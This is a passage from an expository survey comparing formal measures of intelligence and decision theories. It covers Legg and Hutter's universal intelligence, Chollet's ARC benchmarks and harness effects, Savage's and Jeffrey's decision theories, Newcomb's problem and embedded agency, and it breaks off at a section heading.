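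The measure covers every environment (with capped rewards) whose probabilities a computer can calculate. This includes random environments, because a program can calculate the chances of a coin toss without predicting the result. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give each one a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity. Every extra bit in the shortest description of an environment halves its weight. The universal intelligence of a policy is the weighted sum

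Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

over all these environments. They count program lengths on a reference machine for which no complete program is the beginning of another. This guarantees that the weights add up to at most 1, so Υ can't exceed 1 either.

They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is the position in the sequence, also fits the first four numbers, and it gives 58 for the fifth. Someone who answers 10 has preferred the simpler rule, and this counts as intelligent on the test.

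Simple hypotheses can be wrong. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. In the first twelve rounds, every "yes" wins a note and every "no" loses one, so an intelligent player says "yes" in the thirteenth, and the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and live. Summing performance over many environments allows for such cases, because the intelligent player does better in most of the simple ones.

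K(μ) measures how complex the environment μ is, not how hard it is to do well there. A very complex environment might give the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter chose complexity deliberately, because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the whole environment, not just about the part that affects rewards.

They then compared simple agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low, because chess has only a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation should score higher, since most environments have some regularity that it can exploit, but it can't plan ahead. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, an agent that rests at the bottom at step k receives a reward of 2^(−k−4), while one that climbs receives nothing at that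 step and then 2^(−k−1) for sliding down at the next. Climbing and sliding brings more than five times as much reward as resting twice, but an agent that considers only the next reward will rest.

These rankings rest on informal arguments, and one of them seems hasty. Legg and Hutter say that a learner with statistics on the last two steps will generally beat the basic learner, because it can adapt to every regularity that the basic learner can. But the two-step learner also has more table entries to fill. With three possible observations and two actions, it has at least 36, while the basic learner has 6. If rewards halve at every step, the agent that fills its table sooner may well earn more.

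AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest universal intelligence. It uses the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as its prior, updates them after each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over all possible futures. No computer can run it, because K is incomputable. Hutter has proved that AIXI does well in many classes of environment, and he and Legg present the link with AIXI as a strength of their measure. But they derived the measure from the theory of AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence for the measure.

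### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

K depends on the reference machine, and so do the weights. Suppose only two environments matter. On one machine, the first has complexity 2 and the second has complexity 3, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. On another machine, the complexities are reversed.

| Agent | Value in first environment | Value in second environment | Υ with complexities 2 and 3 | Υ with complexities 3 and 2 |
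|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1625 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.2625 |

Agent A is more intelligent on the first machine and agent B on the second, although neither agent's behavior changes. Agent A scores higher whenever the first environment has more than 1.5 times the weight of the second, so a one-bit difference in complexity is enough to determine which agent ranks higher.

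Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, but this can still change an environment's weight enormously because K is in the exponent. If each machine needs a 100-bit interpreter to run the other's programs, the weight could rise or fall by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

Bill Hibbard showed in 2009 that for any environment, there is a reference machine on which an agent's universal intelligence depends almost entirely on its performance in that environment. On one such machine, the one-digit program "0" produces the chosen environment, and every other program must begin with twenty 1s, followed by the code that an ordinary machine would run. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have a weight of less than one in a million. If the chosen environment is chess, Υ is practically half the agent's chess score, and Deep Blue scores higher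 than any general learner that plays worse chess. Hibbard concluded that the measure needs some restriction on the reference machine.

He also proved that, in a finite version of the measure, all agents get the same score if every environment has the same weight. This is because each environment that rewards an action has an otherwise identical counterpart that withholds the reward. Critics had cited an earlier result of this kind, called a "no free lunch" theorem, as proof that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly answered that the theorem doesn't apply because their weights are unequal. However, this means that the measure can rank agents only because of the unequal weights, which come from the reference machine.

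Jan Leike and Hutter himself went further in 2015, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to environments in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. On that machine, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. With the corresponding prior, AIXI also does nothing as long as this still brings in some expected reward, because it is nearly certain that anything else would be disastrous. It therefore never collects the evidence that would correct its belief. On an ordinary machine, an AIXI with a badly chosen prior can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that this kind of intelligence is entirely subjective, whereas the 2007 paper had listed objectivity among the measure's properties.

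Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They suggested using only simple machines, such as those with few internal states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and said that natural choices of machine didn't particularly affect the ranking of their simple agents. They also mentioned an attempt to identify the simplest universal machines mathematically, but thought nobody had found an elegant solution.

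This reply excludes machines built to favour chess or idleness, and it seems reasonable as a practical rule, but it is an expectation rather than a theorem. Counting states and symbols makes sense for Turing machines, but other models of computation have other natural standards of simplicity. A small effect on scores can also change how agents rank. If two agents' values differ by at most 0.01 in every environment, their totals differ by at most 0.01 on every machine, but which agent scores higher may still depend on the machine.

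### Credit for learning, human abilities and prediction

Universal intelligence depends only on the policy. If two agents always respond alike, they get the same score, even if one learned its behaviour in an afternoon and programmers spent a century writing the other. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that this is a mistake, because developers can buy as much skill at a task as they want with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. Leaving out some averaging and weights, the credit for one task is

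skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors and experience are the amounts of relevant information that the system starts with and receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that a system couldn't have got from the best solution to the training examples. If two systems each start with 100 bits of priors and reach the same skill on the same task, but one needs 300 bits of experience and the other 900, the first gets 2.5 times as much credit. A system gets no credit for a test that only repeats its training. Chollet measures all these quantities by program length, so his definition also requires a reference machine.

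Someone also has to choose the tasks. Chollet wanted to compare machines with people, so he designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that assume only basic knowledge of things like objects and counting. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, object that the puzzles still follow human visual conventions, such as treating connected cells as one object, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with those conventions.

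Researchers trained small networks on Sudoku-like puzzles with extra rules, and gave each network the rules either as symbols or as two solved examples. When the test combined familiar rules in new ways, the network given symbols reached 99% accuracy and the one given examples reached 95%. When the test used a rule whose components had never occurred together in training, the network given symbols did worse than one given no information about the rules, while the network given examples did better than both. Which network generalises better therefore depends on how the test differs from training.

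The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy also measured intelligence by behaviour, but on a different scale. In one of her proposals, a policy's intelligence with respect to a given goal and prior is −log₂ of the probability that a randomly chosen program would do at least as well, with shorter programs more likely to be chosen. A policy has about 10 bits of intelligence if one random program in a thousand does as well, and about 20 if only one in a million does. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0.98 to almost any policy and 1 to a perfect one. Perfect play adds at most 0.02 to universal intelligence, however rare it is, but could add many bits on Kosoy's scale.

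Measures of this kind raise the problem that every behaviour is perfect for some goal. A stone perfectly achieves the goal of lying still, and a random sequence of moves perfectly achieves the goal of making exactly those moves. Kosoy's other main proposal takes the length of the shortest program that does as well as the agent and subtracts the length of the shortest description of the agent's goal and beliefs. The goal of making a particular random sequence of moves takes about as many bits to describe as the moves themselves, so the agent scores close to zero. A chess player scores high, because the rules of chess are short and no equally short program is known to play well in a reasonable time. Kosoy's approach has to limit computation because a short program with unlimited time could play perfectly.

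In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and many colleagues defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They used a theory from psychology to divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 just under 60%, and both scored zero on storing long-term memories.

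A profile like this shows where a system is weak, but the total score hides it. A system that could never remember anything new but was perfect in every other way would score 90%. Legg and Hutter had made a broader objection in 2007, that anyone using human tests assumes the test taker isn't a collection of special routines for answering test questions. This is safe to assume about people but not about computers. A program built that way might get a respectable IQ score and be useless for anything else.

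Chen used Carnap's four criteria to compare six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to the environment, learning efficiency and prediction. He preferred prediction because it has explanatory power and researchers can test it, but thought it did not explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. He therefore defined intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

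The definition needs its second half, benefit, because someone can forecast rain perfectly and still get soaked every time. Legg and Hutter made a similar point about tests that only ask the subject to predict a sequence, saying that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". But adding benefit requires someone to decide what counts as a benefit, which is the same decision as choosing a reward function. A single ranking also requires a way to compare an excellent forecaster who rarely acts with a mediocre one who makes good use of every forecast.

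### Credit for short descriptions and low energy use

Two proposals from 2026 measure what a system achieves relative to its physical or informational cost. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence density as

log₂ N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its full description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other. A table of 100 single-digit products at 7 bits each takes 700 bits, so its density is about 6.6/700, or 0.01. A larger table scores even lower, because C grows in proportion to the number of entries while log₂ N hardly grows at all.

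Choi cares more about how density changes with size than about its value at one size. A multiplication program's description stays the same as the numbers get longer, but the program can produce more products, so its density grows without limit. Choi says a system with this property "knows" its domain. A circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length doesn't know addition in this sense, because longer numbers need a larger circuit and the density stays roughly constant.

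This measure clearly distinguishes a general rule from a list of answers. It is less convincing as a scale of intelligence, because it doesn't account for how hard the task is. A program that repeats its input also has a fixed description and an unlimited number of independent outputs. It would probably be shorter than the multiplication program and therefore have a higher density.

In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) defines learning efficiency as the gain in useful structure divided by the energy that the system dissipates while learning. Useful structure is the information that a system's internal state carries about whatever matters for its survival or goals, beyond what its recent observations already provide. This is close to Kolchinsky and Wolpert's semantic information, which he cites. He counts only useful structure because crystals and hurricanes also create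 order, but nobody thinks they are intelligent.

In his example, three agents see two random bits. One bit determines the right action and the other is irrelevant. The first agent learns the rule, the second memorises all four cases, and the third remembers only the irrelevant bit. The energy unit is the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit.

| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Energy used | Useful bits per unit of energy | Success in varied environments |
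|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Memoriser | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| Noise memoriser | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.00 |

The rule learner and the memoriser were both right every time in training. Their accuracy differed only when Djordjevic varied the number of irrelevant bits. The difference in energy is much weaker evidence, because the rule learner's 50% advantage in efficiency follows directly from his assumption that it erases two bits per episode and the memoriser three.

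Djordjevic reports efficiency separately from success across environments because a fully trained system that is no longer learning gains no useful structure, so its learning efficiency is zero however capable it is. He also describes other recent measures that divide by energy, including one by Takahashi and Hayashi based on epiplexity, and argues that none of them makes useful structure its main quantity.

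Legg and Hutter had rejected including resource limits in the definition. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They agreed that getting more intelligence from each unit of computation is an important aim, but thought this requires measuring intelligence first. The rat is a strong example against using efficiency alone, but not against Djordjevic's approach of reporting two numbers, which are both useful to someone paying for the electricity.

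### A lookup table, a learner and a planner

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything that anyone might say. His example, usually called Blockhead, challenges any definition based only on behaviour, including universal intelligence. A finite table can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score. Because total reward can't exceed 1, nearly all of AIXI's expected reward in any environment arrives by some finite step, and only finitely many environments have more than a negligible weight. A table of AIXI's actions up to a late enough step therefore scores almost as well as AIXI does. Legg and Hutter accepted this sort of result, saying that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it works in a wide range of environments.

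Choi's measure gives the opposite result. A Blockhead for 100-word conversations with a 10,000-word vocabulary needs 10^400 entries of about 1,300 bits each, so its density is around 10^(−400), which is effectively zero.

To compare three definitions on the same case, suppose a test consists of 100 unfamiliar puzzles drawn from 2^40 possible ones, and each correct answer earns 0.01. A lookup table contains all the answers, at 40 bits each. A fast learner gets the first 10 puzzles wrong and then solves 90% of the rest. A strong planner gets the first 50 wrong while it works out the rules, and then solves every puzzle. The learner's description takes a million bits and the planner's takes 10,000. For universal intelligence, suppose each system does about as well in the other heavily weighted environments. For Chollet's measure, suppose the learner and the planner have the same negligible priors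 and face the same generalisation difficulty, so their scores depend only on the skill they reach per puzzle of experience.

| System | Total reward (universal intelligence) | Skill per puzzle (Chollet) | Density (Choi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0000000000009 |
| Fast learner | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.00004 |
| Strong planner | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

Each system ranks first on one measure. The table earns the most reward because it never has to learn. It scores zero on Chollet's measure because its builders supplied all the answers, leaving it nothing to generalise. The planner has the highest density only because it has the shortest description, so a planner with a longer description could rank lower while behaving identically. If the test had 1,000 puzzles worth 0.001 each, the planner would earn 0.95 and the learner 0.89, which would also reverse their order on total reward.

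Someone choosing a system for a job that will never change has good reason to prefer the lookup table. If nobody can describe the job in advance, nobody can fill in the table, and the learner's record is more informative. Most disagreements over whether a table could be intelligent seem to arise because people have different jobs in mind.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the boundary of the system

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use for their evaluations, and 55 private ones for a competition. Each game has several levels, and later levels count for more.

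In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each completed level is the ratio of the human baseline number of actions to the player's number, squared. In the paper's example, a level takes a person 10 actions and an AI system 100, so the system scores (10/100)², or 1%. Squaring the ratio can change how systems rank. If all levels counted equally, a system that finished every level in twice the human number of actions would score 25%, while one that matched the human number on half the levels and failed the rest would score 50%. Without the square, both would score 50%.

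*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats efficiency in actions as efficiency in learning, which covers only part of Chollet's definition. The number of actions measures experience within the game but leaves out everything the system learned in training, and the designers can control for that only by making the games unfamiliar. It also leaves out computation, so a system that calculates for an hour before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly.

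On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The higher score cost about $19,000 to obtain, compared with $26,000 for the lower one.

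In a long game, the policy depends on both the trained network and how much of the history the network receives at each step. The two harnesses differ in how much they pass on, so the same network produces two different policies, which the formal model treats as two different agents. Both scores can be correct because they measure different agents.

The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. With the official harness, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own run, which retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. Chollet responded that a harness built for the benchmark or given knowledge of the benchmark's format is unacceptable, but that general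 settings available to every customer are fair. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies' models makes comparisons less equal, but accepted this as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

This rule seems sensible, but it leaves open which comparison to make. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the figures come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own earlier coverage did this, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison. That pair is the right one for judging how much better the newer network is, although even a fixed harness may suit one network better than another. The 99.9% is more relevant to a customer who will use Astra with its reasoning retained.

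A near-perfect score also doesn't settle whether a system is generally intelligent. ARC Prize found that on 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person it had tested, and OpenAI quoted the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. But the foundation said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The two statements are compatible because parity on these games applies only to one set of environments and one way of counting actions. To apply Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, for example, someone would still have to test the system on all ten abilities and decide whether notes that its harness stores count as its own long-term memory.

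## What do decision theories assume about acts, states and utility?

Legg and Hutter take rewards as given when they measure intelligence. Decision theorists start instead from a person's preferences among options, and prove that anyone whose preferences are coherent enough acts as if maximising expected utility. How much they can prove depends on how they define the options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined them as lotteries, Leonard Savage as functions from states to outcomes, and Richard Jeffrey as propositions. The choice of definition matters most when something in the world can predict the agent or resembles it.

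### Lotteries and functions

The probabilities in a lottery are given, as on a roulette wheel, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is needed only to derive utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why an ordering of prizes is not enough to compare lotteries by their average utility. Suppose two prizes are assigned the numbers 2 and 4, and two others 0 and 5. With equal chances, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. But if the numbers represent only an order, the 5 could be replaced by 10, and the second pair would then average 5. Preferences between lotteries prevent this because they determine how large one difference in utility is relative to another.

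The resulting numbers summarise preferences. A warm room has a utility of 1 because the householder prefers it, not the other way round. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* adds that rational people need not calculate expected utility or even have the concept, since the theory assesses choices and doesn't prescribe how to make them. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. Two people can have identical preferences among three holidays, and so identical utilities, even if one thinks the options range from hell to a dream come true and the other finds them all rather poor.

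How plausible the axioms are depends on what a preference is. If it is only a disposition to choose, any two options are comparable, because a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another, and someone may have no such judgement about, say, whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty.

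Outside games of chance, options rarely come with probabilities. According to the philosopher Johanna Thoma, the standard way to set out a decision since Savage's 1954 work has been a table with a row for each act, a column for each state of the world and an outcome in each cell. In her example, someone is deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. Living on the boat leads to storm damage in one state and no damage in the other, while staying in town leads to life as usual in both.

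For Savage, an act is simply such a row, a function that assigns an outcome to every state. He proved that if someone's preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms, there are probabilities P for events (sets of states) and utilities u for outcomes such that the person always prefers the act with the higher value of

Σ P(E) u(o),

where o is the outcome of the act if event E occurs. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities once someone picks a zero and a unit.

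*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) explains the role of two important types of act. A constant act gives the same outcome in every state, so a person's preferences among constant acts show how they rank outcomes. A binary act gives one outcome if an event occurs and another if it doesn't. Someone who would rather have £10 if it rains than £10 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely.

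Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, points out that the probabilities in Savage's representation are unique only if we model people as expected-utility maximisers. We could replace every probability p with 9p + 1 and change the decision rule to undo the replacement, and the new model would fit the same preferences. Concluding that a person actually has the beliefs in Savage's representation therefore requires a further premise about how beliefs relate to choices.

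### The price of constant acts

Savage's theorem requires preferences over all functions from states to outcomes, including impossible ones. The boat table lists two acts, but its two states and three outcomes allow nine functions. One of them is the constant act of living with storm damage on a boat whether or not the boat is seaworthy. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) reports that Savage thought a rational person should be able to compare any two hypothetical acts, even though only a few are ever available. Without the full set, his method of proof fails. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) notes that one can also no longer read utilities off the constant acts.

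Savage also assumed that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose a householder thinks tomorrow is equally likely to be cold or warm, and a portable heater is worth 2 units to her if it is cold and 1 if it is warm. A ticket that wins the heater in cold weather is then worth 1 unit to her, and a ticket that wins it in warm weather is worth 0.5. Savage's method attributes this difference to her beliefs. It gives cold weather a probability of 2/3 and the heater a utility of 1.5 in either state, which yields the same ticket values. If the prize were instead £10, which is worth the same to her in any weather, she would be indifferent between the two tickets. This indifference, together with her preference for the cold-weather heater ticket, would violate one of his axioms. But if every prize were worth twice as much to her in cold weather, her choices would satisfy the axioms, and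 the theorem would still give cold weather a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

She could describe the outcome more fully, as "a heater in cold weather". But no act can produce that outcome in warm weather, so a constant act, which would produce it in every state, is impossible.

Savage called a related difficulty the problem of small worlds. Nobody can describe outcomes in complete detail, so the outcomes in any usable table are themselves gambles. Owning a heater, for example, is a gamble on the weather and the price of electricity. Preferences can satisfy the axioms within a small table yet yield different probabilities than a more detailed table would. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage later said that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of the problem with fixed utilities. Jacques Drèze and Robert Aumann explained that problem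 in full, and noted that Savage's probabilities and utilities are no longer unique without the assumption of fixed utilities.

### The price of probabilities for acts

Jeffrey avoided impossible acts by having people rank propositions. "I live on the boat" is a proposition, and so is "the boat is seaworthy". The desirability of a proposition A is an average over the ways in which it might be true,

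V(A) = Σ P(S | A) V(A and S),

where the states S are any set of propositions of which exactly one is true. Unlike Savage's formula, it gives the same answer however one divides the possibilities into states.

Jeffrey's theorem, which Ethan Bolker proved, determines less than Savage's. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that the preferences don't fix a single probability function. Suppose a person thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, with desirabilities of 1 and −1, and no proposition has a desirability outside that range. Multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + V/2, where V is its desirability, and dividing its desirability by the same factor leaves the ranking of propositions unchanged. Rain now has a probability of 3/4 and a desirability of 2/3, while dry weather has 1/4 and −2. The same preferences are therefore compatible with considering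 rain as likely as dry weather or three times as likely.

Jeffrey's theory also gives acts probabilities, even while the person is still deciding. Several philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, have argued that this makes no sense because "deliberation crowds out prediction". One of their reasons is that someone who bets on her own act has a new motive to perform it. Savage's theory gives acts no probabilities, which some who accept this view count as an advantage. Elliott thinks the view lacks good arguments and counts the omission against Savage. He seems right that people can have beliefs about how they will probably act while they are still deciding, since someone reading a menu can think she will probably order coffee again.

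Jeffrey's theory cannot assign a desirability to an act A that the person is certain not to perform. If P(A) = 0, then P(S | A) is 0/0, which is undefined.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 Robert Nozick published a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person can take only the closed box or take both. Before the person chooses, a predictor puts the $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicts that the person will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Suppose utility is proportional to money.

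| Act | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

By Jeffrey's formula, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Taking one box is worth more whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Choosing by such conditional expectations is called evidential decision theory.

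Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whether the closed box is full or empty. Someone who assigns any fixed probability p to the closed box being full expects p × $1,000,000 from taking only that box and $1,000 more from taking both. Causal decision theorists evaluate an act only by what it would bring about, so they take both boxes.

Savage's formula can support either answer. If the states are the contents of the box, taking both boxes is better in every state. If the states are whether the prediction is right or wrong, with probabilities of 99% and 1%, the formula gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Savage required that the decision not alter the states, and the dispute is over what this means. The contents of the box are causally independent of the choice, because the predictor has already acted, but they are statistically linked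 to it. Whether the prediction is right is statistically independent of the choice, since the probability is 99% either way. But it depends causally on the choice, because once the box is full, taking both makes the prediction wrong.

Evidential decision theorists point out that people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, while people who take both leave with $11,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the two groups faced boxes with different contents, and that among people whose boxes had the same contents, those who took both got $1,000 more.

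Other cases favour causal decision theory. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for tea and heart disease, while tea itself is harmless. Drinking tea is then evidence of heart disease, but giving it up would not lower the risk. Evidentialists often reply that the gene works through a craving, which the person can notice before deciding. Once she has accounted for the craving, drinking tea is no further evidence of disease. This reply helps less with Newcomb's problem, because a good predictor may anticipate the final decision as well as the inclinations behind it.

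### An agent that is part of its environment

All these theories assume that the decision-maker can say what would happen if she performed each act. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) question this assumption in *Embedded Agency*. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. The game is a function from button presses to pictures, so Alexei can compare the results of different inputs. Emmy's act is itself a fact about her environment, and only one act will occur. If she knows enough about herself to predict which one, it isn't clear what "the result of the other act" refers to.

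The main example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program that pays it. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though this procedure looks safe.

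Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0", and suppose P is provable. The agent then finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is true because the $5 note pays 5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's own proof system can prove this. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that whenever such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P itself. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

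Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged this agent slightly by making the $10 its default. An agent that searches for proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first one it finds also takes the $10 in this simple world. But replacing the paying program with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse may make the shortest proof spurious again.

Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Levine describes FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. If there were a proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other, both would find it and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

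*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes one repair for the five-and-ten agent, which is to make it take the $10 if it ever finds a proof that it won't. As long as its proof system proves only truths, no such proof exists, which removes the false condition that made P true. Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and presents two that don't.

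Adding some uncertainty about the act prevents the 0/0 but doesn't ensure sensible predictions. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent is confident that it always takes the left path, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to end badly, and keeps going left for that reason alone.

The agent could try every act occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. This works for the two notes, but an act done unpredictably can have different results from the same act done reliably. Suppose an employer can read the program of an agent applying to be a security guard. A rare, random theft might do the agent no harm, because the employer can't foresee it, but the employer would never hire an agent whose policy is to steal.

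Examples like this one suggest choosing a policy instead of a single act. In another of their examples, Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. She loses p² dollars, so she loses nothing by showing a low card. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer a high card whenever she hides one, so she loses $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that would have seemed best beforehand, so she hides even a low card. The theory requires an earlier self who could foresee every situation, which is difficult for an agent smaller than its world.

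### Universal agents that predict themselves

Like Alexei, AIXI acts from outside the environments it considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant called joint AIXI, which uses one universal prior to predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that this predictor can fail even in an environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the predictor gives to the correct reward never settles at 1. These sequences are incomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. The predictor's probabilities add up to less than 1 because some of the programs in its prior stop producing output. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the predictor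 learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to random environments, but the question is open.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) develops a broader theory. Its agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which determines the probabilities of both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent treats an action it is considering as evidence about which universe it is in. A causal version would update its beliefs only on observations.

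For example, suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent assigns 45% probability to a universe in which both cooperate, 45% to one in which both defect, and 10% to one in which each player tosses a fair coin. If the agent cooperates, the probability that its copy cooperates is 95%, so it expects 2.85 points. If it defects, the probability that its copy cooperates is 5%, so it expects 1.2. An agent that reasons causally keeps the probability that its copy cooperates at 50% for both actions, so it expects 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

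This is Newcomb's problem again, with the copy in place of the predictor. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach because it allows new ways to cooperate and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities. A causal decision theorist need not accept either as a reason to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues also show that a prior favouring simple universes leads an agent to expect others to resemble it, since one program used twice has a shorter description than two different programs. That supports the agent's prediction about its copy, but a causal decision theorist can agree with the prediction and still defect.

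To avoid the 0/0 problem, Meulemans and colleagues require every action to have a probability above zero, and including one completely random universe in the agent's prior is enough. Demski and Garrabrant found this remedy insufficient, because the prediction for an action the agent neglects may come entirely from strange universes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions become accurate if its prior gives some weight to the actual universe, but their proof covers only the actions the agent takes.

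Even that condition is hard to meet, because the actual universe contains the agent. Adding a hypothesis about the agent changes its beliefs, which may change its behaviour and make the new hypothesis false. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some sets of hypotheses include a true one even though the agent's behaviour depends on the set. One of their constructions uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The result shows that Emmy's situation is mathematically consistent, at least for agents with unlimited computing power.

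### Goals as predictions

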